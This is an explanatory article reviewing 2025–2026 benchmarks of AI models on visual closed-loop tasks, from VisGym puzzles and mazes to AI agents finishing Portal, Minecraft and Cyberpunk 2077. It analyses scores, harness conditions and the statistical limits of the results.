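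Jia and colleagues repeated all three tasks with four ways of placing the camera. These are GPT-5.4's scores in percent:

| Camera | Reads the setting | Judges the goal | Completes the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | 60.0 | 70.0 | 45.8 |
| Shows the most varied surfaces | 52.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Imitates human preferences | 56.0 | 54.0 | 62.5 |
| Adapts to the part in use | 88.0 | 86.0 | 81.9 |

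With two of the cameras, GPT-5.4 completed adjustments more often than it read settings correctly. Going from 10 to 40 minutes takes four correct decisions: three increases and a stop. If each decision required an exact reading, 52% accuracy would give a success rate of about 7%. But a model that mistakes 20 minutes for 30 will still turn the knob the right way if the goal is 60, and it looks again after each turn.

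But the percentages are consistent with only 25 pictures for reading and 72 closed-loop episodes, so the difference between 52.0% and 62.5% could easily be chance. The older models in the test did much worse in closed-loop control. With the fixed camera, GPT-4o read 52.0% of the settings but completed only 15.3% of the adjustments. Jia and colleagues describe one fixed-camera episode in which the model went back and forth between "off" and 10 minutes until it ran out of steps.

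The camera made a large difference for all three models. Switching from the fixed position to the adaptive camera raised their average from 50.7% to 69.3% for reading and from 30.6% to 65.7% for adjusting. Some apparent control failures may therefore be due to a poor view. However, the adaptive camera's software is already given the part that the task involves, an advantage that a robot may lack.

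### Pictures that need more than one look

With a good camera angle, the model doesn't have to search for the relevant detail. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested that search directly in *An Exam for Active Observers*, using a benchmark called ActiveVision. It has 17 tasks of three kinds: scanning a whole picture, tracing a path and comparing details in different places. For example, a model may have to count the separate fields in an aerial photo, follow a tangled rope and list the labels along it, or find every fabric patch that matches a template.

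A program draws a random layout with a known answer, and an image generator turns it into a realistic picture. The layouts are too irregular to describe briefly. Twenty scattered dots, for example, have 190 pairwise spatial relations. A model that describes the picture once and then reasons only from that description will probably lose information needed for the answer.

In July 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 items (10.6%), the best result among six models, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per item. Without the picture, GPT-5.5 solved 2 items. Results for individual tasks are unreliable because each task has only five items, so a model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five about a third of the time. But the overall difference between people and models is far too large to be due to chance.

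GPT-5.5 counted 93.8% of the ROSE grids correctly with its thinking mode off, but scored only 10.6% on ActiveVision at its highest reasoning setting. Both tests are static, yet the gap between these scores is far larger than any model's drop from counting to clicking in ROSE. ROSE's grids divide the picture into neat cells for the model, unlike the tangled rope in ActiveVision.

Zhang and colleagues found that the models missed a larger share of the objects in more crowded pictures. When tracing a path, the models usually went wrong in the first step or two, rather than through small errors that built up along the way. In several runs of the comparison tasks, the model reported no differences for almost every pair.

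Zhang and colleagues also let coding agents write programs to analyse the pictures and inspect the results, which turns the test into a kind of loop. GPT-5.5's score rose to 37.6% and Claude Fable 5's to 50.6%. The agents did best at comparing shapes, which a program can measure. On the tracing tasks, the GPT-5.5 agent solved only 1 of 25 items. In one maze, a Claude agent's program classified a shadowed hedge as a path, and the agent accepted the route even though the picture it had just made showed the error.

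Newer models also vary in how much they gain from repeated inspection. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (November 2026) gave models tools for examining scientific images, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, at 64%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task.

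## VisGym: which conditions make short visual tasks fail

The ROSE controls could separate several causes of failure because the researchers changed one thing at a time. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to closed loops, using 17 small environments that include mazes, puzzles, counting tasks and a simulated robot arm. Each experiment changed only one condition of the task, such as how much of its own history the model gets.

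### A maze and a jigsaw

In the 3D maze, the model sees a first-person view of the corridor and has to reach a red sphere. It can move one step forward, turn left, right or around, or stop. The easy mazes measure 7 × 7 and the hard ones 9 × 9. The sphere may be out of sight for most of the route, so it helps to remember which corridors were dead ends. In one published 9 × 9 example, a program with access to the map reaches the sphere in 15 forward moves and four turns, then stops.

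The jigsaw is a photograph cut into a 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 grid and shuffled. The model can swap two pieces or give a new order for all of them. Nothing is hidden, so a model that works out the right order can finish in two steps, by reordering the pieces and then stopping. That makes the jigsaw close to a static question, except that the model can look at the result and try again. Average scores fell to almost zero on the 3 × 3 puzzle, which has 362,880 possible orders, compared with 24 for the 2 × 2.

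After each action, the environment returns a new picture and a line of text, such as "Cannot move into a wall." In the standard set-up, the model gets the instruction and the full history, including earlier written feedback, at every step. To succeed, the model has to choose "stop" when the task is complete. It has 20 steps on easy settings and 30 on hard ones, and the environment shows how many are left.

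Each model played 70 episodes per task and setting. A success rate of 30% on a single task therefore has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. For an average over all 17 tasks, the margin is less than 3 points.

### Scores from early 2026

The best of the 12 models, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded in 46.6% of easy episodes and 26.0% of hard ones. The *VisGym* project page predates the Gemini 3 Pro results and gives the figures for GPT-5, the best model at the time, which succeeded in 26.4% of easy episodes and 12.6% of hard ones.

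Most models' successful episodes clustered at 3 to 5 steps, and longer successes were rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models handle long visual interactions poorly, but the pattern must also partly reflect which tasks the models could do at all. They did best at pointing to an object and at counting, which require little more than giving an answer and stopping. On the 3D maze, which requires many steps, the average success rate was below 5%.

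Nobody seems to have published VisGym scores for models released after Gemini 3 Pro. The closest evidence comes from *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), which tests how well general models follow written directions from a first-person view. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 83.0% of episodes, Claude Opus 5.5 in 82.3% and GPT-6 Astra in 75.7%, compared with 46.0% for the older GPT-5.5. Successful episodes took Fable an average of 35 turns and Opus 29. Following written directions is easier than searching a maze, so these results don't show how the models would score on VisGym, but they show that current models can succeed in visual episodes much longer than five steps.

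### When a longer history hurts

Wang and colleagues ran their controlled experiments on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models, Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.5V. Each experiment covered four or five tasks. Most of the results are in bar charts without exact values. Each bar covers few episodes, so small differences on a single task mean little.

The first experiment varied how many turns of history the model received: only the current turn, the last two, the last four, or all of them. The tasks were a maze seen from above, a sliding-block puzzle, moving a robot gripper to a marker, and lining up a matchstick with a target ("matchstick rotation"). Scores generally rose with history up to about four turns and fell when the model received all of it. But Gemini did well with a long history in the maze, as did GPT-5 on matchstick rotation, and Gemini got steadily worse on the sliding-block puzzle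 as its history grew.

The full history is at most 30 turns. Wang and colleagues tested no length between four turns and the full history, so the best length could be eight turns or fifteen. The two conditions are identical for the first four steps, so any difference must come from episodes that last longer. Since most successes were short, many of those longer episodes had probably already gone wrong by then.

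*MOON* (2026) suggests that this matters a great deal. It tested four navigation models that follow written directions through simulated buildings. From the same position, each model continued once with its visual history and once with only the instruction and the current picture. These are the success rates in percent:

| Situation | With history | History cleared |
|---|---|---|
| On the route | 76.0 | 48.3 |
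| Just after leaving the route | 13.7 | 28.6 |
| Ten or more steps later | 13.1 | 26.3 |

History helped a model that was on course but hurt one that was lost. Removing only the pictures from the wrong corridor raised the last row's 13.1% to just 16.3%, so being misled by those pictures does not seem to be the main cause of the harm. A history from a different building did almost as much harm as the real one, and a history of random noise did more than half as much.

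The harm seems to come largely from having a long history at all. Just after leaving the route, the models went on without turning in 48% of cases, but in only 11% once their history was cleared. An expert in the same position would have done so in 2% of cases. *MOON* calls the models' tendency to keep going "behavioral inertia". These models learned from recordings of expert routes, in which the history is a reliable guide to the next move. As with the driving models that copied good drivers, the history can become unreliable once the model is somewhere the expert would not have been.

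It's unclear whether the same mechanism affects general models such as GPT-5, which were not trained mainly to copy expert routes. In VisGym, models repeated their last action less often when they had more history, which is the opposite of inertia. For these models too, the value of a history probably depends on whether the episode is going well, and an average over all episodes hides this.

Other work finds both harm and benefit:

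- *CheeseBench* (2026), which adapts tests for laboratory rodents, found that a small Qwen model tended to do better with a shorter history even when all its input was text. Long histories can therefore cause trouble without any images, although the experiment used only 15 trials per environment.
- In *HumanCLAW* (2026), where a model finds and uses objects through a body that it controls, a few past pictures made little difference and too many lowered performance. Removing the written history was far worse: success at interacting with objects fell to zero.
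- *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) blanked out parts of a robot model's visual history. The model failed when the missing pictures contained something it needed, such as an earlier pick-up that it had to count, but blanking out irrelevant pictures did no harm.

How the old pictures are stored also matters. Su, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *When History Is Multimodal*, gave Gemini 3.5 Flash web-search tasks that involve images, and compared ways of handling a history that had grown too long. The figures are accuracy in percent on two benchmarks:

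| What happens to the older history | BrowseComp-V³ | MM-BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 27.3 | 23.3 |
| Delete it | 24.7 | 21.8 |
| Delete only older tool results | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| Summarise it in words | 24.0 | 21.0 |
| Keep text and images as compact pictures | 31.7 | 28.5 |

Keeping everything worked better than deleting older results on one benchmark and worse on the other. The compact version did best on both, but its advantage disappeared when Su and colleagues left out the original images and kept only the text. So old images can be useful, at least in web searches, where an image found earlier may still contain the answer. In a sliding-block puzzle, the current image already shows the whole board, so older ones only show what the model has tried.

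### The same puzzle as a picture and as text

For the second experiment, Wang and colleagues drew four of the puzzles with text characters instead of images. A small maze might look like this, with # for a wall, A for the agent and T for the target:

```
#######
#A..#.#
###.#.#
#.....#
#.###T#
#######
```

When the tasks are given as text instead of pictures, the rules and actions stay the same, but the model no longer has to find the walls in an image. GPT-5 improved on most of the tasks, and its success rate was often three to four times as high as with pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one task, got worse on another and changed little on the other two. The open models did badly with both text and pictures.

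GPT-5 could evidently plan well enough to solve many of the puzzles it failed as pictures, so it mostly had trouble reading the image. The open models must have had another problem as well, since they still did poorly without the image. Gemini's result is harder to explain, but it may have had less to gain from text because it was one of the better models at picture puzzles that need precise alignment.

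The exception was the matchstick equation, in which the model has to correct a sum by moving one or two matches. All four models did much better with the picture. In the text version, each digit is drawn across several lines with irregular spacing, so the model has to piece together its shape from characters that are far apart in the input. A text maze is easier because each character stands for one cell. But on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, Jia and colleagues, who also ran the air-fryer test, found that pictures worked better than text grids and took up much less of the model's input.

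Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about perception in *AgentVQA*. They turned situations from web browsing, robotics, games and other agent tasks into separate questions and tested a larger set of 22 models. Most errors came from failing to locate things or track changes, and fewer from misunderstanding the task or reasoning badly about it. But a model answering separate questions has little opportunity to lose track of its own plan, so this method may understate planning failures.

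### Noticing that nothing moved

If a model walks into a wall in the 3D maze, the next picture is the same as the last one. The model normally also gets written feedback that the move failed. Wang and colleagues removed this feedback from both mazes, the sliding-block puzzle and the matchstick equation, so the models had to rely on the pictures alone. Average success fell for all four models.

In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues say the models may be unable to see the change between two pictures, to work out what it means, or both. The models therefore earned their standard VisGym scores with some help that a robot may not have.

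One possible cause is that most open models process each image separately and compare images only after converting them into a more abstract form, when small differences may already be lost. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Visual Encoders for Vision-Language Models*, added layers that let a model use the previous image while it processes the current one. In a test that involved measuring the distance between dots in two separate images, the average error fell from 1.17 to 0.56 (in hundredths of the normalised distance).

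However, a control version with the same kind of added layers but no access to the previous image reached 0.62, so most of that improvement did not come from comparing images. The new design also made the model slightly better at predicting a solver's next action on four VisGym tasks, but the experiment did not measure whether the model completed more tasks.

### When seeing the goal backfires

In the next experiment, the model saw a picture of the finished puzzle before it started. This should make a jigsaw much easier, because the model only has to match the pieces to the picture. Success rates rose substantially across the five tasks but stayed far from perfect. Working out what the solution should look like was therefore a large part of the difficulty.

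GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with the goal picture than without it on two of the tasks, the matchstick equation and the zoom-in puzzle. In the zoom-in puzzle, the model has to put several views of the same photograph in order from wide to close. The models often stopped early even though the puzzle visibly didn't match the goal.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues showed Gemini 100 pairs of starting and goal pictures, side by side, and asked whether the two pictures in each pair looked exactly the same. Gemini wrongly answered yes for 80% of the zoom-in puzzles and 57% of the matchstick equations. It made the same mistake for 18% of the colour-matching puzzles, 2% of the jigsaws and 0% of the puzzles in which irregular pieces fill a grid. Gemini didn't say yes to everything, so the errors seem to depend on how subtle the difference between the pictures is.

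This is an unusually direct link between an error on a static question and a failure in a loop. If the model wrongly identifies the puzzle as already matching the goal, stopping is the correct response to that match, and the episode ends before the model can find its mistake. Without the goal picture, the same weakness does less harm because the model can't make a false match and stop because of it.

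### Demonstrations that explore first

Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on examples produced by programs that solve the tasks. It then beat frontier models, which had no such training, on most of the tasks. A small model can therefore learn many of the tasks, so the larger models' low scores don't mean that the tasks are intrinsically hard.

The content of the demonstrations made a large difference on tasks with hidden information. In matchstick rotation, the model doesn't know how far a movement of one unit will shift the match on the screen. The ordinary demonstrations reached the target in three moves. The program that produced them knew the scale and could calculate the last move, but a model copying that move had to guess its size. In the revised demonstrations, the first two moves were one unit long, which showed the scale, and the third lined up the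 match. Training on the revised demonstrations raised the model's success rate from 32.9% to 70.0%.

The same idea worked for rotating a 3D object to match a picture. The revised demonstrations first turned the object fully around each axis so the model could see it from every side. According to the *VisGym* project page, success rose from 28.6% to 62.4%. Further training on the ordinary demonstrations made the model worse again, so the gain did not come simply from more training. But the experiment covered only two tasks and one small model, and it doesn't show whether a frontier model would do better if instructed to explore first.

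The training results suggest a different main weakness from the one GPT-5's text results suggest. Wang and colleagues trained the model's image-processing part and language part separately. Training the language part, which has to combine what the model saw at different steps, helped more on most tasks, especially those that hid part of the scene or the effect of an action. The zoom-in puzzle gained mainly from better image processing. The base model also mattered, mostly on harder tasks. After the same training on easy tasks, Qwen2.5-VL scored 59% on seven of those tasks and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B scored 64%, but Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate was almost twice as high on the harder versions.

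### Four patterns in failed episodes

Success rates don't show what a model did wrong, so Wang and colleagues used a program called StringSight to search the episode records. GPT-4.1 first described the undesirable behaviour in each record, and the program grouped similar descriptions. The researchers examined the most common groups by hand and settled on four patterns. GPT-4.1 then went through the records again and labelled each with any of the four patterns it contained.

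- **Repeated actions.** GPT-5 swapped the same two pieces of a 2 × 2 jigsaw six times in a row, which left the puzzle exactly as it had started.
- **Lost state.** In the maze seen from above, Claude Sonnet 4 tried to go left and hit a wall. Nine steps later it was back in the same place and tried to go left again, although the earlier feedback was still in its history.
- **Early stopping.** Gemma 3 27B made 12 illegal moves on a matchstick equation, wrote "I give up" and stopped with 17 steps left.
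- **Ignored visual evidence.** Gemini 2.5 Pro kept rotating an object in the same direction while each turn took it further from the target.

Repeated actions appeared in more than 60% of the records, and in 87% of those from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model specialised for operating screens. The other patterns were less common overall, though GPT-4.1 found that models ignored visual evidence in up to 70% of the maze records.

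These labels are better for finding examples than for measuring causes. Repetition may be a symptom rather than a cause, since a model that can't tell what to do next may repeat its last action. The instructions for GPT-4.1 also defined early stopping as ending before the step limit, without requiring that the task be unfinished. Read literally, that definition would include a jigsaw solved correctly in two steps.

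The labels are even harder to interpret in the experiment without written feedback. Models succeeded less often, yet GPT-4.1 found fewer repeated actions and fewer cases of lost state. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models were failing in a way the four patterns don't cover. But to save money, they had GPT-4.1 label these records without the pictures. Without the feedback as well, the records gave little sign that a move had hit a wall, so GPT-4.1 could easily have missed a model repeating a mistake.

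The evidence for early stopping is better, because later work found it without relying on these labels. Removing the checking step from the *HumanCLAW* harness shortened episodes from an average of 78.5 steps to 47.5. *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) hid a handwritten digit behind a mask and let models move a small window over it. The models could recognise the digits almost perfectly when they saw the whole image. With the window, they often answered long before they had used up their moves, and many kept an early wrong guess even after seeing evidence against it. Some models saw most of the image and still failed to put the pieces together.

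## Video games: VideoGameBench, Portal, Minecraft and Cyberpunk 2077

*VisGym* episodes end after at most 30 steps, and the environment waits for each move. A commercial video game can take tens of hours, and in most action games the enemies keep moving even when the player does nothing. In May 2025, the best of five leading models reached one checkpoint across ten games from the 1990s. By December 2026, AI agents had finished Portal, Minecraft and the main story of Cyberpunk 2077.

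The agents played under very different conditions, though. Portal paused while the model worked out its next move, and the Minecraft agents received no images at all. Only the Cyberpunk agent played from the screen in real time, and it had trained on thousands of hours of gameplay.

### Ten games from the 1990s

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) collects 23 Game Boy and MS-DOS games and uses ten of them as the test. Seven of the ten are public, including Doom II, Civilization and The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening. The other three are secret, so that developers can't tune a system to them.

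The model gets the raw screen image, a list of the controls and a short description of the goal. The rules forbid any other help, such as a map drawn over the image or data read from the game's memory. A simple harness gives the model the last few frames and its own earlier comments, and lets it keep written notes, which it updates after every step. The model replies with a command such as "press A" or "hold Up for 2 seconds". Half a second after the action, the harness sends a new image.

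To measure progress automatically, Zhang and colleagues took pictures of checkpoints, such as the end of a level, from walkthrough videos on YouTube. Software turns each picture into a short code that barely changes if the picture changes only slightly. It does the same with every frame of the model's game, and when the two codes are close enough, the model has reached the checkpoint. The score for a game depends on where its furthest checkpoint appears in the video. If that is $\tau_g$ minutes into a video of $T_g$ minutes, the overall score is

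$$S = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{g=1}^{10}\frac{\tau_g}{T_g}$$

A checkpoint two minutes into a 40-minute video is worth 5% of that game, and so 0.5% of the benchmark.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 0.48%, all of it from reaching the first checkpoint in Kirby's Dream Land, which is worth 4.8% of that game. GPT-4o scored 0.09%, from a little progress in Pokémon Crystal, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick scored zero. These scores come from one run per model on each game, but repeated runs of Gemini on three games varied little. All five models are long out of date.

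### What pausing the game changed

Zhang and colleagues observed that models replied so slowly that the game had often changed before their action arrived, so they made a second version, VideoGameBench Lite, which pauses the game while the model chooses its next action. Its three test games are Doom II, Kirby's Dream Land and Link's Awakening. Gemini scored 1.6% on this version, more than three times its score in real time.

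That comparison is misleading because the first score is an average over ten games and the second over three. On the three games the versions share, Gemini reached the same single checkpoint in both, in Kirby's Dream Land, so its real-time score on those games would also be 1.6%. Pausing helped GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which reached the Kirby checkpoint only when the game paused for them. The other two models scored zero in both versions.

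Zhang and colleagues say that every model played considerably better with the pause, even in Doom II, where none reached a checkpoint. That may be true, since a model gets no credit for anything it does before the first checkpoint. But the models still got almost nowhere with unlimited time to reply, so slow replies were not the only problem.

### Six seconds behind

Newer models are far more capable, but they can still be too slow for an action game. *AutoPILOT* (2026), a harness for playing games in real time, measured a median of 6.1 seconds per reply for GPT-6.1 Sol at its low-effort setting. At that speed, each action responds to a picture about six seconds old, and the model can make only about ten decisions a minute.

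Suppose an enemy takes three seconds to cross the screen. If the model's action arrives 0.2 seconds after the picture, the enemy has moved by 7% of the screen's width, and a shot aimed at its old position may still hit. If the action arrives after 6.1 seconds, the enemy left the screen at least 3.1 seconds earlier. Understanding the picture better won't fix this unless the model can predict where everything will be when its action arrives.

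One remedy is to let the model delegate fast actions. With *AutoPILOT*, the model can start a macro (a prepared series of inputs) or a controller (a small program that keeps operating the game), and certain events then return control to the model. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), the model writes a program in advance that plays from the screen by itself. In one recorded 60-second game that never paused, the program had a median response time of 5.5 milliseconds and scored 3,192 against a target of 1,024.

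Even there, the total delay was much longer than the computing time, because the harness sent inputs at fixed intervals, five times a second. In one step described in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, the program had its answer ready in 5 milliseconds, but the harness sent the key press 201 milliseconds after the observation. Latency therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

Most test designers instead pause the game while the model plans. *PlayCraft* (2026), a system that uses AI players to help design games, stops all timers and animations during planning. It also requires the model to choose every control action itself, without writing a program. Because of the pauses, *PlayCraft* doesn't test whether a model can act quickly, but it does avoid the concern that good play through *AutoPILOT* may partly reflect programming skill.

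Pausing the game can also give a model an advantage over people, because a person has only a fraction of a second to decide when to jump, whereas the model has no time limit. But once the model has sent a series of inputs, it may be unable to correct them until they finish, so a long series amounts to a period of open-loop control.

### Clicking, dragging and misreading

To find out what else was holding the models back, Zhang and colleagues built three much simpler practice games. In the first, the player clicks on circles that appear one at a time. In the second, the player drags circles along a path, and in the third, the player moves a marker through grid mazes with the arrow keys. Each game has ten targets, and the models had 250 actions. These are the shares of targets completed, in percent:

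| | Clicking | Dragging | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 0 | 60 |

One of the researchers completed all three games using the same pictures and commands as the models, so the interface can't explain the models' failures. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro could evidently locate a circle precisely enough to click on it, but they almost always failed at dragging, which requires a whole path of correct positions. Gemini 2.0 Flash didn't hit a single circle but did better in the mazes than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so skill with arrow keys doesn't seem to depend on skill with a mouse.

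The models failed in several ways in the full games. In Link's Awakening, every model correctly noted that the exit was at the bottom of the first room, but then kept pressing "down" without first moving the character sideways to line up with the door. This resembles the failure of the driving models that described a scene correctly but chose the wrong action. In Doom II, Gemini 2.0 Flash used up its ammunition on an enemy that was already dead. When GPT-4o entered a new area of the same game, it overwrote its notes on where it had been and then went back and forth between the same places.

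Training can greatly improve how well a model controls a game. *Game2Player* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on recorded gameplay. One game left out of the training data was Give Up, a platformer in which the length of a key press largely determines how far the character jumps. Within 100 steps, the original model completed 12.3% of the game and the trained model completed 92.5%. The trained model set the length of its key presses 47% of the time, up from 1% before training.

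In a bowling game, also absent from the training data, the original model destroyed two of 40 bricks and the trained model destroyed 39. The trained model spent 29 of its 100 steps only waiting and following the ball. These are selected case studies, so the average gain may be smaller. But both models had the same harness instructions, so training is the likely cause of the better timing.

### Pokémon with and without help

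Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0% on Pokémon Crystal in VideoGameBench. In the same year, it finished Pokémon Blue, a very similar game, on the livestream *Gemini Plays Pokémon*. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the harness.

The livestream's harness marked on the screen which squares the character could walk on, read the game's memory to draw a map of the areas already explored, and included a tool for finding routes. The developer changed the harness several times during the run and sometimes gave direct instructions, such as which floor to stay on. Most of this help compensates for abilities that the models lacked in VideoGameBench. With walkable squares marked, the model doesn't have to judge whether a tile is a path or a wall, and the map serves the same purpose as the notes that GPT-4o overwrote.

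This comparison isn't controlled, because the games differ, VideoGameBench ends runs that make too little progress, and nobody removed the livestream's aids one at a time to see which mattered. It does show that finishing Pokémon is a result of Gemini 2.5 Pro and its harness together, not of the model alone.

### 5,734 unfamiliar games

Another drawback of using famous games as tests is that a model's training data may include dozens of online walkthroughs for them. *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this problem with PlaySuite, a benchmark of 5,734 small games by independent developers, taken from the website itch.io and from PyWeek, a game-writing competition. VideoGameBench, the largest earlier benchmark in the paper's comparison, has 23 games.

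The model gets the current picture, the game's title and genre, any instructions from the developer, and in some runs a history of up to ten earlier steps. If the instructions don't explain the controls, the model has to find them by trying keys. The game pauses while the model generates its reply.

Nobody could write a scoring program for each of several thousand games, so another model, Qwen3.5-9B, watches a video of each attempt at one frame per second. It lists the events that it sees, with times, and a fixed rule converts the list into one of five levels:

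- **None (0):** no sign that the model controls the game.
- **Minimal (1):** at least two distinct interactions that show control.
- **Partial (2):** a higher score, or a new area or level.
- **Substantial (3):** an intermediate objective, or both kinds of partial progress.
- **Completed (4):** visible evidence that the model finished the game.

Varghese and colleagues compared this judge with six people on 60 videos. The judge was within one level of a person's rating 90.4% of the time, and two people were within one level of each other 93.0% of the time. This measure is lenient, since two people who picked levels at random would be that close 52% of the time. On Krippendorff's alpha, a stricter measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the six people scored 0.624, and adding the judge lowered this only to 0.605. The judge therefore agrees with people nearly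 as well as they agree with each other, but people often disagree about how far a model got. Averaging over thousands of games would largely cancel out random disagreements, but not a consistent bias, such as missing events that take less than a second.

The 14 models are all open, with roughly 2 to 30 billion parameters, and include general multimodal models and models specialised for operating computers. They made meaningful progress in only a minority of the games, even though a slight rise in the score is enough for level 2. They repeatedly had trouble locating things on the screen, choosing and carrying out the right control, and changing course after a mistake. Since the clock was stopped, slow replies can't explain these failures. PlaySuite has no results for closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much better the frontier models would do on unfamiliar games.

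### Three finished games

All three of the games that agents finished in late 2026 are well known. The table compares the conditions.

| | Portal | Minecraft | Cyberpunk 2077 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2026 | October 2026 | December 2026 |
| Player | GPT-6 Astra | Four Gemini 4 Argon agents | Lumine 2 |
| Clock | Stops while the model works out its next move | Keeps running | Keeps running |
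| Observation | Screenshots, plus exact position and viewing direction | Text from a code library, no images | Screen images, five per second |
| Action | Prepared series of inputs, up to about 99 seconds long | JavaScript programs, median 33.5 seconds | Keyboard and mouse, every 0.2 seconds |
| Training on gameplay | General model, no special training reported | General model, no special training | Over 10,000 hours across 134 games |
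| Human help | Interface built by a hobbyist, no walkthrough | Standard library with route-finding, no intervention | None reported during play |
| Total time | About 24 hours, with 2 hours of play | 27 hours 14 minutes | 23.7 hours |

Each column describes one finished run, so it doesn't give a success rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. If a team makes several attempts and publishes only the one that worked, that success is even weaker evidence, because a setup that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries.

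The Minecraft team best addresses whether a published run was picked from many. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, say that they published the first run they launched, but that a single run can't show how reliable the setup is. Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, notes that the published material on Lumine 2 contains no success rates for individual games and no count of retries. However, Lumine 2 finished several long storylines, so a single lucky run is an unlikely explanation.

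### Portal: time to think and a known position

In Portal, the player gets through a series of rooms by shooting two linked holes into the walls, floors and ceilings and stepping into one and out of the other. A hobbyist known as CozyBlaze connected GPT-6 Astra to the game through a tool that can pause it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, the model finished the game in 3,336 tool calls, at a list price of $571. Notebookcheck reports that the model had no walkthrough or scripted help.

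The run took almost 24 hours, but according to tbreak only about two of those were active play. Each tool call averaged roughly 2 seconds of play and 24 seconds of waiting. If the game had not paused during the waits, a gun turret could have shot at the motionless player for those 24 seconds.

According to KOCPC, the harness also gave the model the character's exact position and viewing direction as numbers, along with screenshots 360 pixels high. A person has to get this information by looking at the screen, and losing track of it was a common failure in the *VisGym* mazes. The model could therefore check whether a move worked by comparing coordinates instead of noticing a small difference between two screenshots.

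The model still had the difficult tasks of recognising the parts of each room, working out a route through the portals and turning that route into precise movements. The run is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can do this in a 3D game when it has enough time and knows its own position. Some of the solutions may have come from memory, because Portal came out in 2007 and guides to every room are easy to find. CozyBlaze said the run should not count as a benchmark.

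### Minecraft: 2,783 programs and no pictures

To finish Minecraft, a player has to defeat the Ender Dragon. This takes a long series of steps, which include making tools, collecting rare materials in a dangerous underworld called the Nether, and finding a buried portal. Faldor and colleagues put four agents into a randomly generated world with a one-paragraph prompt that told them to defeat the dragon but gave no advice on strategy. The agents could talk in the game's chat and share notes.

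The agents wrote short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library that controls a Minecraft character, and read the text that came back without ever seeing the game. Mineflayer reports exactly which blocks and creatures are nearby, including blocks hidden behind solid rock, and its route-finding plugin steers around obstacles. The agents could also read the dragon's internal state. The run therefore provides no evidence about vision. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from the screen remains much harder.

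Exact data helped one agent locate the buried portal. Players search for it by throwing Eyes of Ender, which fly towards it. The agent threw two from different places, recorded each flight every 50 milliseconds to four decimal places, and calculated where the two lines crossed. That point was 43 metres from the portal room, which was 1.3 km from the agents' village. An agent with only pictures would have had to estimate both directions by eye.

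Each player had a program active only about 40% of the time. The game kept running during the rest, while the agent read results or wrote its next program. The agents found ways to work around this delay. They ran a background program to stop their characters from drowning. To fight Endermen, which are nearly three blocks tall, they built shelters with ceilings two blocks high, where the monsters couldn't reach them. When one agent drowned carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender, another picked them up two and a half minutes before they would have vanished. A slow player can meet a deadline measured in minutes much more easily than one measured in tenths of a second.

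Errors ended 22% of the team's programs, and its characters died 605 times. If any error had ended the run, the chance of getting through even 20 programs would have been $0.78^{20}$, or 0.7%. The agents could run 2,783 programs because mistakes in Minecraft are mostly recoverable. A dead player returns to its bed, and teammates can often collect what it dropped. The number of steps an agent completes is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy per step unless we also know the consequences of an error.

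Some mistakes lasted for hours. The agents opened the portal after 13 hours and then spent nearly 14 hours on the dragon, which killed them 69 times. Crystals on top of tall pillars kept healing it, but no agent pointed this out until about 21 hours into the run. The crystals are a basic part of this fight, and Gemini 4 Argon knows a great deal about Minecraft from its training. As with the door in Link's Awakening, the model did not use what it knew when it needed to.

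Two other projects had already defeated the dragon with language models. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent used 37 ready-made Minecraft tools at a higher difficulty. The other used a fixed world and a game setting that removes most monsters. Faldor and colleagues' claim to be first therefore depends on their stricter conditions, above all the lack of human-written Minecraft tools.

### Cyberpunk 2077: from the screen, in real time

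*Lumine 2* (Tan et al., 2026) describes the only one of the three agents that played much as a person does. It receives the screen image and returns keyboard and mouse actions while the game runs. It finished the main stories of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours and Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23, and the first large storyline of Genshin Impact in 14.3. Faisal puts the average player's time for Cyberpunk at 27.3 hours.

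According to Faisal, the model is based on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, and runs on a single consumer graphics card that also runs the game. Its small size helps make real-time play possible. It can act every 0.2 seconds, so it could have taken more than 420,000 actions during the Cyberpunk run. GPT-6.1 Sol's median reply takes 6.1 seconds, about 30 times as long.

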